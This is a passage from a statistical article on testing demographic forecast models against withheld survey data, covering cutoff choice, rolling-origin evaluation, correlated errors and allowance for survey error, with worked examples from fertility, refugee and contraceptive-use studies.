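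The smallest set to withhold is each country's latest survey. In the cooking-fuel data, this would remove at most 150 surveys, about 14% of the total, so the tested model would be nearly as good as the one in use. *Enhancing the use of family planning service statistics* (2024) describes a test of this kind for contraceptive use. The modellers chose it to replicate a typical use of their model. They compared a version that used only surveys with one that also used records from family-planning services, and the second did better on every measure. The test suits their purpose because service records can fill the gap between the last survey and the present.

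With this rule, however, the modeller cannot choose the horizon. It is two years for country P and ten for country Q, and an average over both would be hard to apply to any particular forecast. Alexander and Alkema had a similar mixture of horizons in their test on neonatal mortality, because a country's latest series could include estimates for many past years. Where a country had only one series, they withheld its latest 20% of observations. Their 80%, 90% and 95% intervals contained about 79%, 88% and 93% of the withheld values. This is good evidence that the model can predict the next batch of data, but it doesn't show how well the model would forecast five years ahead.

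A calendar cutoff seems the best main test for the WHO, because it issues estimates for all countries at the same time. Withholding the last five years of each country's record would be a useful second check, because this tests predictions against more surveys at the longest horizon and includes countries that have not run a survey for years.

### Three cutoffs for one fertility model

Susmann and Alkema ran the same test with cutoffs at 2003, 2008 and 2013. They forecast the total fertility rate, the average number of children a woman would have if the birth rates of a given period applied throughout her life. In most countries this rate falls from a high level to a low one, and forecasting models estimate how fast it falls at each level. BayesTFR, a model the UN has used for its projections, assumes the speed of decline follows a curve of one particular form. Susmann and Alkema instead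 use B-splines, smooth curves made of joined polynomial pieces, so that the data can determine the curve's shape.

This test used UN estimates for five-year periods as its observations. Both models treat these estimates as exact, so there is no survey error to add, and the credible and prediction intervals are the same. For each cutoff, Susmann and Alkema fitted the models to the earlier periods and forecast the later ones. They scored only the latest withheld value in each country, because errors within a country tend to be similar. The published percentages correspond to 161 countries at each cutoff.

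In all three tests, the models predict each country's latest fertility estimate, but from a different cutoff year. All the estimates come from the UN's 2019 revision, so the cutoffs are about 16, 11 and 6 years before its publication. The table gives results for BayesTFR and for the version of the B-spline model that Susmann and Alkema chose for their main results.

| Cutoff | Model | Values inside the 80% interval | Interval width (children) | Median absolute error (children) |
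|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | BayesTFR | 84% | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| 2003 | B-spline | 85% | 1.16 | 0.21 |
| 2008 | BayesTFR | 88% | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| 2008 | B-spline | 88% | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| 2013 | BayesTFR | 94% | 0.53 | 0.035 |
| 2013 | B-spline | 95% | 0.60 | 0.054 |

BayesTFR is slightly cautious but otherwise well calibrated at the 2003 horizon, while its intervals are much too wide at the 2013 horizon. How well calibrated it appears therefore depends on the horizon tested.

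When the cutoff moved from 2013 back to 2003, the typical error of BayesTFR became about seven times as large, while its intervals became less than twice as wide. If forecast errors are normally distributed with the spread the model states, an 80% interval should be about 3.8 times as wide as the median absolute error. For BayesTFR the ratio was 4.0 with the cutoff at 2003, 6.9 at 2008 and 15 at 2013. The errors were not exactly normal, since ten countries fell outside their intervals even at the 2013 cutoff, but the ratio clearly fell as more years were withheld.

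One likely cause is that BayesTFR adds an independent random shock in each five-year period. Independent shocks partly cancel out, so their combined spread grows roughly with the square root of the number of periods. But if fertility in a country falls more slowly than the model predicts in one period, it may well do so again in the next, and the errors add up.

The direction of the errors fits this explanation. With the cutoff at 2013, the median difference between observed and predicted fertility was close to zero. Observed fertility was higher than forecast by a median of 0.05 children with the cutoff at 2008 and 0.15 with the cutoff at 2003. With the 2003 cutoff, 24 countries were above their intervals and only one was below, whereas a well-calibrated model would have about 16 on each side. The overall coverage of 84% looks good only because the shortage of countries below their intervals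 offsets the excess above.

The very small error at 2013 may also overstate BayesTFR's accuracy. Surveys arrive late, so the UN's estimates for the latest years must depend partly on extrapolation, and BayesTFR may do well because it extrapolates in a similar way. In Africa, where data are sparse, its median absolute error at 2013 was 0.017 children, compared with 0.049 in Europe. It seems unlikely that African fertility was easier to forecast. The estimates for earlier years have a related problem, because the 2019 revision could use surveys from after each cutoff.

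The ranking of the two models also changed with the forecast horizon. The B-spline model had the smaller median error for 2003, and BayesTFR had the smaller one for 2008 and 2013, so a modeller would have to decide how far ahead to forecast before choosing between them.

### Other tests with two lengths

Life expectancy shows an even clearer reversal. Li and Raftery (2019), in *Accounting for Smoking in Forecasting Mortality and Life Expectancy*, built a model that accounts for past smoking and tested it on 2010–2015 and on 2000–2015. For men, the 80% intervals were too wide in the five-year test, where they contained 91% of the observed values, and somewhat too narrow in the fifteen-year test, where they contained 74%. The mean absolute error rose by about 85%, from 0.52 to 0.96 years, while the typical half-width of the intervals rose by about 56%, from 0.77 to 1.20 years. The fifteen-year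 results average over three five-year periods, so coverage at the longest horizon may have been lower than 74%.

Ševčíková, Raftery and Gerland (2017), in *Probabilistic Projection of Subnational Total Fertility Rates*, forecast fertility for 1,092 regions in 47 countries. In a test on 1995–2010, the 80% intervals of their best method contained 82% of the observed values. When they started the test in 1990 instead, coverage fell to 70%, and the mean absolute error rose from 0.21 to 0.32 children per woman. Carrying the last value forward gave much larger errors, 0.37 in the shorter test and 0.59 in the longer one.

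The cause of the change is less certain here. The longer test also included the early 1990s, and the forecasts that began in 1990 were too high by 0.21 children on average, compared with 0.09 for those that began in 1995. Fertility may have fallen unusually fast in those years, in which case even a short forecast made in 1990 would have been too high. Two cutoffs are not enough to tell whether the horizon or the years tested caused the difference, because changing the cutoff changes both. Separating these effects requires comparing several cutoffs at the same horizon.

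### Contraceptive use with two cutoffs

Susmann and Alkema also tested their model on the share of married women who use modern contraception. This test is closer to the cooking-fuel problem because it uses real surveys (1,020 after exclusions). They used cutoffs of 2010 and 2015 and again scored only the latest withheld survey in each country.

With the cutoff at 2010, the 95% intervals of the main B-spline model were 32 percentage points wide and contained 94.7% of the surveys, and the median absolute error was 4.6 points. With the cutoff at 2015, the intervals were 23.5 points wide and contained 92.9%, and the median absolute error was 3.7 points. Coverage was slightly higher when more years were withheld, the opposite of the pattern for fertility.

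The difference is too small to mean much. The percentages are based on 133 countries for the first cutoff and 99 for the second, and seven surveys fell outside their intervals in each test. Susmann and Alkema warned against reading too much into differences based on so few withheld surveys. An earlier cutoff also lets forecasters test more countries, because more had run a survey since 2010 than since 2015.

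Errors and widths grew much less with the horizon than they did for fertility. One reason is that every comparison includes survey error, which does not depend on how far ahead the forecast goes. If surveys are typically wrong by several points, even a perfect forecast of the latent value will typically miss them by that much. The fertility test had no such minimum error, so its errors could be close to zero at short horizons.

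The model's predictions still drifted slowly toward too much contraceptive use, with a median error of 0.8 points for the 2015 cutoff and 1.5 points for the 2010 cutoff. The simpler logistic model that Susmann and Alkema used for comparison overpredicted by 2.1 and 3.2 points. Such a drift matters for projections to 2030 because it may keep growing after the last year the test covers.

### Reporting results by horizon

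A single coverage figure for the whole withheld period can hide these changes. Suppose the cooking-fuel model's 95% intervals contained 99% of surveys one year ahead, 98% at two years, 96% at three, 93% at four and 89% at five. With equal numbers of surveys at each horizon, overall coverage would be exactly 95%. The intervals would look well calibrated, although they would be too wide for current estimates and too narrow for five-year projections.

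With only 45 surveys a year, figures for single horizons would be noisy, so a reasonable compromise is to group the horizons by use. Stoner and colleagues could have reported one set of results for horizons of one and two years, which correspond to the delay in survey data, and another for three to five years, which correspond to short projections. At the assumed rate, the groups would have about 90 and 135 surveys. The results for each group should include coverage, interval width, typical error, and the number of surveys and countries.

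## One cutoff or several, and the danger of choosing it afterwards

A test with one cutoff covers one stretch of history. If those years were unusually calm, the forecasts will look more accurate than they would in other periods. A second cutoff at a different horizon will not reveal whether this happened, as the regional fertility tests showed. The modeller needs errors at the same horizon from several cutoffs, which come from moving the cutoff forward and repeating the test each time. Forecasters call this a rolling origin, and the standard account is Tashman (2000), *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy*.

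### The rolling origin, step by step

With the cooking-fuel surveys, a rolling-origin test could go like this:

1. Fit the model to the surveys up to the end of 2007 and forecast the surveys of the next five years.
2. Add the surveys from 2008, refit the model, and forecast the five years after 2008.
3. Continue one year at a time until the cutoff reaches the end of 2016, when only the surveys from 2017 are left to forecast.
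4. Group the errors by horizon, so that the one-year-ahead errors from all ten cutoffs are together, then the two-year-ahead errors, and so on.

At 45 surveys a year, the one-year group has 450 surveys. The five-year group has 270, because only six of the cutoffs (2007 to 2012) have surveys five years later. The single cutoff at 2012 gave 45 surveys at each horizon.

The modeller can train each refit on an expanding or a fixed window. An *expanding window* includes everything from 1990 up to the cutoff. A *fixed window* includes only the latest years, for example the latest 18, and drops the oldest year whenever it adds a new one. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, note that an expanding window uses the data most efficiently if the process is stable. A fixed window copes better with abrupt changes and gives every cutoff about the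 same amount of training data, but its estimates are less precise. For household surveys the expanding window is usually better, since a ten-year window would leave the average country with three surveys.

Every refit has to follow the same rules against leakage as a single test. For instance, if the modeller tuned the smoothness penalties on the full dataset, information from the withheld years leaks into all ten refits.

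### Why ten cutoffs are not ten independent tests

The ten cutoffs in the scheme above produce 1,800 pairs of a forecast and a survey, but these pairs include only 450 different surveys. A survey from 2014 appears five times, once for each cutoff from 2009 to 2013. If that survey counted gas users wrongly, all five forecasts will probably miss its result.

Grouping by horizon removes this repetition but leaves another. Suppose the latent value follows a random walk. A forecast made at the end of 2011 for 2016 misses by the sum of the yearly changes from 2012 to 2016, and one made at the end of 2012 for 2017 misses by the sum from 2013 to 2017. The two errors share four of their five changes, so their correlation is 4/5. In general, two errors at horizon h from cutoffs k years apart have a correlation of (h − k)/h, which falls to zero when the cutoffs are h years apart.

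This greatly reduces what the extra cutoffs are worth. For one country with n successive cutoffs, the average error is as precise as the average of

n² / (n + 2 Σ (n − k)(h − k)/h)

independent errors, where the sum runs over k from 1 to n − 1 and leaves out any k above h. With six cutoffs and a five-year horizon, this is 36/22, or about 1.6. Errors in the surveys themselves dilute the correlation, so the real figure would be somewhat higher, but it would still be far below six.

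One remedy is to space the cutoffs as far apart as the forecast horizon. Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019) apply the same idea in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, where they suggest computing the standard error of M-step forecasts from only every Mth value. For five-year forecasts of cooking fuels, cutoffs at the ends of 2002, 2007 and 2012 would give three test periods that don't overlap, but the earliest refit would have only about 425 surveys.

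Another remedy is to keep all the cutoffs and allow for the correlation in the standard error, but this works poorly in short series. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that the estimated variance in tests of multi-step forecasts can often be negative, which a true variance cannot be. Coroneo and Iacone (2021), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, found that the Diebold–Mariano test loses power as the correlation grows. Some software does not correct for the correlation. The documentation that rOpenSci hosts for one R package describes its reported standard error as "a crude approximation" that may miss serial correlation.

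Errors can also be correlated between countries. A jump in the world price of bottled gas would push many of the 2017 surveys away from their forecasts in the same direction. Testing on more separate periods helps with such shocks much more than adding countries does, which is the main reason to use several cutoffs when a single one already gives a few hundred surveys.

### Refugee projections at six cutoffs

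Susmann and Raftery (2024), in *Bayesian Projection of Refugee and Asylum Seeker Populations*, tested their model in this way. The model projects the number of refugees and asylum seekers from each country as a share of its population. It divides each country's record into crises, and in each crisis the share rises to a peak along a logistic (S-shaped) curve and then declines along another. If a crisis has not peaked yet, the model must also predict when it will. The United Nations needs such figures for its population projections, and currently assumes that two-thirds of refugees return home within five years.

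For each cutoff, Susmann and Raftery removed all later observations and ran the whole procedure again, including the division into crises. The table gives the mean absolute errors at three horizons. The paper does not state the unit, which is probably percentage points of the origin country's population.

| Horizon | Cutoff | Countries | Inside 80% interval | Inside 90% interval | Inside 95% interval | Error of model | Error of benchmark |
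|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2016 | 25 | 88.0% | 88.0% | 88.0% | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 1 year | 2017 | 26 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 1 year | 2018 | 26 | 96.2% | 100% | 100% | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 1 year | 2019 | 28 | 96.4% | 96.4% | 96.4% | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 1 year | 2020 | 29 | 89.7% | 89.7% | 93.1% | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| 5 years | 2011 | 16 | 75.0% | 81.2% | 87.5% | 1.46 | 1.58 |
| 5 years | 2016 | 22 | 81.8% | 86.4% | 100% | 1.85 | 1.76 |
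| 10 years | 2011 | 13 | 76.9% | 84.6% | 84.6% | 2.26 | 2.28 |

The one-year rows show that the model's error was more than five times as large with the 2016 cutoff as with the 2018 cutoff, although most of the countries were the same. A modeller who had tested only the 2018 cutoff would have reported very accurate forecasts with intervals that were, if anything, too wide. With the 2016 cutoff, three of the 25 countries fell outside even the 95% intervals.

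Average coverage over the five one-year cutoffs is 94.0% for the 80% intervals and 95.5% for the 95% intervals. The second figure is close to its target, but the first is much too high. Most errors were small compared with the intervals and a few were very large, so the normal distribution the model uses for its yearly errors probably has the wrong shape.

The longer horizons include few countries. The ten-year forecast is tested on only 13, so each country changes coverage by almost eight percentage points. For the five-year forecasts from 2016, the paper's text gives 77.3% and 95.5% where its table gives 81.8% and 100%, and each difference amounts to a single country. The longer forecasts also overlap with the shorter ones. The ten-year forecast covers the same years as the two five-year forecasts together, and 2016 to 2021 includes all five one-year periods. Susmann and Raftery warn that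 the small numbers make strong conclusions difficult.

Their model did better than the benchmark at every one-year cutoff, but at five years each did better once, and at ten years they were almost equal. The benchmark is meant to represent the UN's rule, but the formula in the paper does not quite match it. If the formula is read as a decline, two-thirds of refugees are still abroad after five years, compared with one-third under the rule. The table is therefore weak evidence about the rule.

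The test also left out every country in which a new crisis began after the cutoff. This is understandable because the model does not predict new crises, but a forecaster in 2011 could not have known which countries to leave out. The rule also removes more countries at longer horizons. From the 2016 cutoff, 25 countries remained at one year and 22 at five. The coverage at five and ten years therefore applies only to countries that had no new crisis, and would probably be lower if all countries were included.

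### Avoiding most of the refits

A rolling origin with many cutoffs can be slow, since a Bayesian model may take hours to fit. Bürkner and colleagues developed a shortcut for the version they call leave-future-out cross-validation, in which the cutoff moves forward one observation at a time. The score to compute is

Σ log p(y_{i+1}, …, y_{i+M} | y_1, …, y_i)

where the sum runs over the cutoffs i. Each term is the logarithm of the probability density that the model, fitted to the first i observations, gave to the next M observations. Higher is better.

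The shortcut reuses an old fit. Suppose the last full fit used the first i* observations and produced a few thousand parameter draws, each a plausible set of values. To imitate a fit to the first i observations, the method keeps the same draws but gives draw θ the weight

w(θ) = p(y_{i*+1} | θ, earlier data) × … × p(y_i | θ, earlier data)

Draws that predicted the added observations well get more weight. As the cutoff moves away from the last fit, a few draws get most of the weight and the result becomes unreliable. The method therefore smooths the largest weights by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution, which describes the tails of other distributions. Its shape parameter k measures how extreme the largest weights are. When k rises above 0.7, the method refits the model and resumes reweighting from there.

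In simulations with series of 200 observations, Bürkner and colleagues had to refit the model at no more than 3% of the points, and the approximate scores closely matched the exact ones. For 98 yearly measurements of Lake Huron's water level, three refits were enough for 78 one-year forecasts, with an approximate score of −93.62 and an exact score of −93.48. For the cherry blossom dates in Kyoto, six refits were enough for 727 forecasts. The method was about 25 to 100 times faster than refitting at every point. The approximation was less accurate for forecasts four steps ahead, and the method needed more refits when it started from the full dataset and moved backwards.

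In the Lake Huron example, leaving out one observation at a time while keeping the later ones raised the score to −88.9, which made the model look better at forecasting than it was. Random removal had the same effect in the mortality studies.

For survey models the shortcut is probably less useful. When several series depend on one another, Bürkner and colleagues say that the weights must come from all of them jointly. One more year of cooking-fuel data adds about 45 surveys at once to a model with many parameters for each country, so very few draws would fit all the new surveys well. The package that rOpenSci documents scores each group separately, but it still refits whenever k is too high in any one group, which would happen often with 150 countries. A yearly rolling origin needs only about ten refits, though, so a modeller can usually run them all.

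*Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (Liu, Van Niekerk and Rue, 2025) avoids refits in a different way for a large class of hierarchical models. For each observation, the method removes that observation and those most informative about it, then adjusts the full fit instead of refitting the model. In a simple time series, this removes a block of neighbours on both sides. This is a harder test than leaving out one observation, but it still tests how well the model fills gaps, because the model is still fitted to later data. Users can also define the groups themselves, which could solve Alkema and Ann's problem of removing all the observations from one survey.

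### Comparing a model with a baseline

Forecasters also use withheld data to test whether a model beats a baseline by more than chance would explain. Hansen and Timmermann studied how the cutoff affects this test for regression models on one long series, refitted to all the data so far after each observation. Their simplest case can be worked out in full.

Suppose there are n observations y_t = β + ε_t, where the errors ε_t are independent with variance σ². The baseline always forecasts zero. The model forecasts each observation with m_{t−1}, the mean of all the earlier ones. The first share r of the data serves only to start the estimate, and the forecasts cover the rest. The scaled gain in squared error is

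G = (1/σ²) Σ [ y_t² − (y_t − m_{t−1})² ]

where the sum runs over the forecast observations. It is positive if the model did better than the baseline.

First let β be zero, so that the baseline is exactly right. Each term in the brackets then equals 2m_{t−1}ε_t − m²_{t−1}. Write B(u) for the sum of the first un observations divided by σ√n. For large n, B behaves like Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, and B(u) has mean 0 and variance u. The mean of the first un observations is σB(u)/(u√n), so the gain tends to

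2 ∫ (B/u) dB − ∫ (B²/u²) du

with both integrals running from r to 1. Itô's rule, which is the chain rule for Brownian motion, gives

d(B²/u) = 2(B/u) dB − (B²/u²) du + du/u

The first two terms on the right are exactly what the integrals contain. Integrating from r to 1 therefore gives

G → B(1)² − B(r)²/r + log r

where log is the natural logarithm. B(1)² and B(r)²/r both have a mean of 1 and cancel on average, which leaves a mean gain of log r. This is negative because r is below 1. It is the price of estimation: the model has to estimate a mean that the baseline already has right. A direct count confirms it. After t observations the estimated mean has variance σ²/t, which adds 1/t to the scaled squared error of the next forecast, and the sum of 1/t from rn to n is about log(1/r).

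Now suppose the true mean is not zero but β = cσ/√n. The standardised effect c is the true mean measured in standard errors of the full-sample estimate, so c = 2 is an effect that a study of all the data would detect about half the time. The gain acquires two more terms, c²(1 − r) and 2c[B(1) − B(r)]. The second has a mean of zero, so the mean gain is

c²(1 − r) + log r

The table gives its value for c = 2. The last column is the effect's contribution divided by 2√(1 − r), the standard deviation the gain would have if there were no effect.

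| Share r for first estimation | Contribution of the effect | Price of estimation | Mean gain | Contribution in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.20 | −1.61 | 1.59 | 1.79 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | −0.69 | 1.31 | 1.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | −0.22 | 0.58 | 0.89 |

The critical value of a statistical test already allows for estimation error, so the test's power depends mostly on the last column. Evidence of the effect grows in proportion to the length of the test period, while the noise grows only with its square root. Hansen and Timmermann accordingly found that power falls as r rises. They later calculated, in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, that moving the start of the test from a quarter of the way through the data to three-quarters reduces power as much as discarding about 42% of the sample. They did not conclude that r should be as small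 as possible, because the first estimates need enough data to behave well.

The formula also shows that a correct model can forecast slightly worse than a wrong baseline. With c = 1, the mean gain is −0.81, −0.19 and −0.02 for the three values of r, because the effect, though real, is so small that estimating it adds more error than including it removes.

### Choosing the cutoff after seeing the results

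All of these calculations assume that the forecaster fixed r before looking at the results. Hansen and Timmermann simulated what happens when r is chosen afterwards, running a test at the 5% level at every split from 10% to 90% of the sample in a case with no real effect. At least one split gave a significant result about 15% of the time when the model had one extra predictor, and nearly 22% of the time when it had five. Depending on the number of predictors, the corresponding rates were 3.7% to 5.5% for a 1% test and 25% to 38% for a 10% test.

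The false positive rates would be far higher if neighbouring splits didn't share most of their data, since ten independent tests at the 5% level give at least one false positive about 40% of the time. Even so, searching only the splits between 80% and 90% produced a false positive more than 10% of the time. False positives tended to come from late splits, which have short test periods, while a large real effect tended to give its smallest p-value at an early split. A significant result from a short test at the end of a series therefore deserves the most suspicion.

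Researchers in a field can collectively search for a favorable cutoff without anyone cheating, because they tend to reuse test periods with which others have published good results.

Hansen and Timmermann's correction compares the smallest p-value over all the splits with a stricter threshold. With one extra predictor, that p-value must be below 1.3% to be significant at the 5% level, and below 2.9% at the 10% level. They applied the correction to monthly returns on the S&P 500 stock index from 1926 to 2010. A model based on the default spread, the difference in yield between riskier and safer corporate bonds, seemed to beat a constant forecast when the test started between the early 1950s and the early 1970s. Its smallest p-value was 3.4%, which is not significant after the correction, even at the 10% level. A model based on the dividend yield had a smallest p-value below 0.1% and remained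 significant.

Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, worked at the same time on a related problem, the choice of estimation window size. In the exchange-rate studies they list, this window ranged from about 8 to 26 years. Their method computes the test statistic for every window between 15% and 85% of the sample, then compares either the largest value or the average with its own critical value. It applies to fixed and expanding windows, and to a wider range of models than Hansen and Timmermann's test.

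Rossi and Inoue also warn that a researcher who picks one window arbitrarily may miss an effect that another window would have revealed. In their application, the evidence that economic models can forecast exchange rates became stronger when they searched over windows and corrected for the search. With such a correction, a researcher can legitimately try many cutoffs, but the results must meet a stricter threshold.

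The same temptation exists with coverage. Susmann and Alkema published all three of their tests of BayesTFR, but someone who wanted to make the model look well calibrated could have published only the test with the 2003 cutoff, where coverage was closest to the nominal level.

### The case for using all the data

The formula for G makes precise Diebold's complaint that held-out tests waste data. B(1)² is the square of the ordinary t-statistic for the mean, computed from all the data, and B(r)²/r is the same quantity computed from only the first share r. The held-out comparison therefore subtracts an earlier, noisier version of the full-sample test from the test itself. In their paper on equivalence, Hansen and Timmermann proved that this holds for regression models in general when one model contains the other.

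In the example with c = 2, the effect shifts the full-sample statistic by 4, or 2.8 of its standard deviations. For the held-out comparison, the largest shift in the table is 1.8 standard deviations. This is only a rough guide to power because the two statistics have differently shaped distributions, but the full-sample test is clearly stronger. Diebold welcomed the result on his blog and concluded that, at least in the settings Hansen and Timmermann consider, held-out comparison of models reduces power and "delivers no extra benefit".

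Models that look good on the full sample often fail on withheld data, so many researchers had defended held-out tests as stricter. Inoue and Kilian (2002), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, showed that the two kinds of test are equally reliable when there is no real effect, provided that each uses the right critical values. In the published version, Inoue and Kilian (2005) argued that neither data mining nor unmodelled structural change plausibly explains why full-sample tests find effects more often. If they are right, many failures on withheld data reflect the held-out test's weakness at detecting real effects.

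The best reply, in Hansen and Timmermann's (2015) *Comment*, a response to Diebold, concerns searches over many models. Adding k useless predictors to a regression lowers its squared error on the training data by kσ² on average, because they fit noise, and raises its squared error on new data by the same amount. Useless models are therefore less likely to look good on new data. In a simulation with 50 observations, a single model with four useless predictors beat the true model by a given margin 5% of the time on the training data. A researcher had to try 4,845 such models to have the same 5% chance of finding one that reached that margin on new data. When the researcher chose the predictors from a pool of 25 and judged the models on the training data, the chance was over 70%.

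Hansen and Timmermann acknowledge that this protection has limits. It largely disappears if the test adjusts for the accuracy that complex models lose by estimating more parameters, as some newer tests do, and choosing the split after seeing the results weakens it further. They recommend reporting results for both the withheld data and the full sample, since a model that does well on the first but poorly on the second is more likely to have been lucky.

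A second reply is that the full-sample test checks whether an effect exists, while a forecaster wants to know whether the estimated model, with all its estimation error, predicts better than the alternative. The example with c = 1 shows that the answers can differ. Held-out forecasts can also reveal periods in which a model stopped working, which a single full-sample statistic would hide.

### What does not apply to a single test of a survey model

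The cooking-fuel test differs from Hansen and Timmermann's setting in ways that change the advice. The most important is that Stoner and colleagues fitted the model once and forecast five years from that fit, without refitting as new surveys arrived. In the simple example, this means that the estimated mean keeps its initial variance of σ²/(rn) through all n(1 − r) forecasts. The price of estimation is then (1 − r)/r instead of log(1/r), and the mean gain is

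(1 − r)(c² − 1/r)

For c = 2 this gives −0.80 at r = 0.2, 1.00 at r = 0.5 and 0.55 at r = 0.8. The early cutoff was the best of the three with constant refitting, but it is now the worst because the model makes a long run of forecasts from a poor estimate. The mean gain is largest at r = 1/c, here half the data. The case for a long test period therefore depends on using a rolling origin, and does not justify withholding most of the surveys in a single test.

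The figures of 15% and 1.3% do not apply to survey models either, because they are for one long series and models that refit after every observation. A survey model has about 150 short series, with errors correlated within and between countries. To find the equivalent figures, the modeller would have to simulate many datasets from the fitted model and run every candidate cutoff on each, which would take far too long for most models of this kind.

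The dispute over full-sample tests also matters less here, because it is about choosing between models, not the coverage of one model's intervals. If the WHO wanted to know whether national income improves its forecasts, the loss of power would matter, and a full-sample comparison would be a sensible first step.

The danger of choosing the cutoff after seeing the results still applies, and it is easier to prevent than to correct. The WHO's modellers could announce cutoffs at the ends of 2010, 2015 and 2020 before running anything, refit the model for each one, and publish the results for every cutoff and horizon. The three test periods would barely overlap at horizons of up to five years, and readers could see whether the coverage of 92% to 99% from the 2012 cutoff was typical.

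## From a forecast of the true value to a forecast of the next survey

Using more cutoffs gives more comparisons, but each is still between a forecast and a survey that may be wrong. If a model predicts that 40% of a country's rural households cook mainly with wood and a later survey finds 46%, the forecast, the survey, or both could be wrong. A fair test allows for survey error by turning the forecast of the true value into a forecast of what a survey would report.

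### Sampling and non-sampling error

*Sampling error* arises because a survey interviews only part of the population. Statisticians can estimate it from the survey's records. For their maternal mortality model, BMat, Alkema and colleagues used the jackknife method, which recomputes a survey's result many times, leaving out a different part of the sample each time, and measures how much the results vary. Where they lacked the records, they assumed a standard error of at least about 25% of the result.

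*Non-sampling error* covers everything else, such as when interviewers miss a region or a doctor records the wrong cause of death. A larger sample does not reduce it, and a survey's own records usually do not reveal it. It can also push every result in the same direction. A special study of deaths in Japan in 2005 found that the official register understated maternal deaths by 35%.

Susmann and Alkema combined the two errors in a simple model for their surveys of contraceptive use:

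y ~ N(η, s² + σ²)

Here y is the survey's result, η is the latent value in that country and year, s is the standard deviation of the survey's sampling error, and σ is the standard deviation of the extra error typical of its type of source. The squares of s and σ are added because the model treats the two errors as independent. Susmann and Alkema took s as known and estimated a separate σ for each type of source. They also restricted the distribution to values between 0 and 1, since y is a share. The formula assumes that errors average zero, and Susmann and Alkema dropped 96 observations that the database marked as biased.

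Liu and Raftery kept biased sources and estimated their bias. For Nigeria, they estimated that direct estimates of fertility from the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), an international programme of household surveys, were 0.11 children too high on average, with a standard deviation of 0.38. Indirect estimates from malaria surveys, which demographers derive from less detailed data, were 0.75 too high, with a standard deviation of 1.09. If a model forecasts a true value of 5.7 children with a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95% prediction interval is about 4.9 to 6.8 for a direct DHS estimate and 4.2 to 8.7 for an indirect estimate from a malaria survey.

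The cooking-fuel model does not separate the two kinds of error. About half of its surveys have no recorded number of respondents, so Stoner and colleagues converted every result into a count out of a notional 10,000 people and used the survey scatter in each country to account for the remaining variation. The model therefore gives the same prediction interval for a small survey as for a census in the same country and year.

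### Simulating a withheld survey

The simulation works as in the cooking-fuel test, except that the scatter now depends on the survey. For each plausible curve, the computer takes the latent value η for the withheld survey's country and year and the σ for its type of source, then draws one result from N(η, s² + σ²), using the survey's own s.

The 95% prediction interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the simulated results. The same percentiles of the latent values give the 95% credible interval. Like Stoner and colleagues, Susmann and Alkema call the prediction interval a credible interval in their results on contraceptive use.

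The withheld survey's s is information from after the cutoff, because nobody knows a survey's sampling error before it takes place. This is mostly harmless, since s depends mainly on the size and design of the sample. But a forecaster who publishes a prediction interval in advance has to assume a sample size.

### How survey error hides a bad forecast

Suppose a model forecasts the share of households that cook with gas. The forecast of the latent value has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the next survey will have a sampling error of 1.5 points, and its type of source has a non-sampling error of 3 points. The standard deviation of the survey result around the forecast is then

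√(2² + 1.5² + 3²) = √15.25 ≈ 3.9 points

The 95% credible interval extends 3.9 points on either side of the forecast, and the 95% prediction interval extends 7.7 points. If the modeller ignored survey error and compared surveys with the credible intervals, only 68% of the surveys would fall inside, and a good model would look badly overconfident.

The opposite mistake is harder to notice. Suppose an overconfident model gives its forecast of the true value a standard deviation of 1 point, when the standard deviation of its errors is really 2. Its predicted standard deviation for a new survey is then √(1² + 1.5² + 3²) = 3.5 points. Its 95% prediction intervals extend 6.9 points either side and still contain about 92% of surveys. But its 95% credible intervals for the true value, which is what policy makers want to know, extend only 2 points either side and contain it about 67% of the time.

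How much of the model's overconfidence a test reveals depends on the quality of the surveys. In the table, the overconfident model stays the same and only the total survey error changes.

| Total survey error (points) | Surveys inside 95% prediction intervals | True values inside 95% credible intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 88% | 67% |
| 3.4 (the example) | 92% | 67% |
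| 5 | 94% | 67% |

Noisier surveys make the model look better. In the cooking-fuel test, the lowest coverage for any fuel and area was 92%, so such a test could miss an error of this size in the trends.

An overconfident model can even have perfect coverage. If it also overestimates the non-sampling error, at about 3.5 points instead of 3, its predicted scatter for the surveys is correct, and its 95% prediction intervals contain 95% of them. This combination is quite likely in practice, because a curve that is too stiff misses real changes in the latent value. Those changes are then counted as survey error, so the estimate of σ is too large while the trend looks too certain.

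Testing the model separately on the most precise surveys can reveal the problem. So can averaging several surveys from one country, because the survey errors partly cancel while the forecast error remains. With four surveys whose errors are independent, the overconfident model's 95% intervals for the average would contain the observed average only 86% of the time. But few countries run four surveys in five years, and averaging does not remove a bias that all four share.

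### Fertility forecasts and a changing outcome

Another option is to judge a forecast by an official estimate that combines many sources. Liu and Raftery did this for BayesTFR, which originally treated the UN's estimates of past fertility as exact. Their version adds a layer that models errors in the underlying data. Each simulated future therefore starts from a different plausible past, and the prediction intervals widen most in countries that rely on surveys.

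Liu and Raftery trained both versions of the model on data up to 2005 and forecast average fertility in 2005–2010 and 2010–2015 for 201 countries, 402 values in all. They treated the UN's estimates from its 2015 revision as the truth. In the paper published in 2020, allowing for uncertainty about the past raised the coverage of the 80% intervals from 64.0% to 77.8%, and that of the 95% intervals from 80.1% to 92.1%. In their 2018 preprint, they had reported smaller gains, from 74.0% to 79.6% and from 86.7% to 94.5%.

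The mean absolute error fell only from 0.250 to 0.242 children, so the better coverage must have come mostly from wider intervals. For 2005–2010, 20.9% of outcomes were above the new method's 80% intervals and only 1.0% were below. Fertility was still falling more slowly than the model predicted, and allowing for more uncertainty in the starting point did not correct this.

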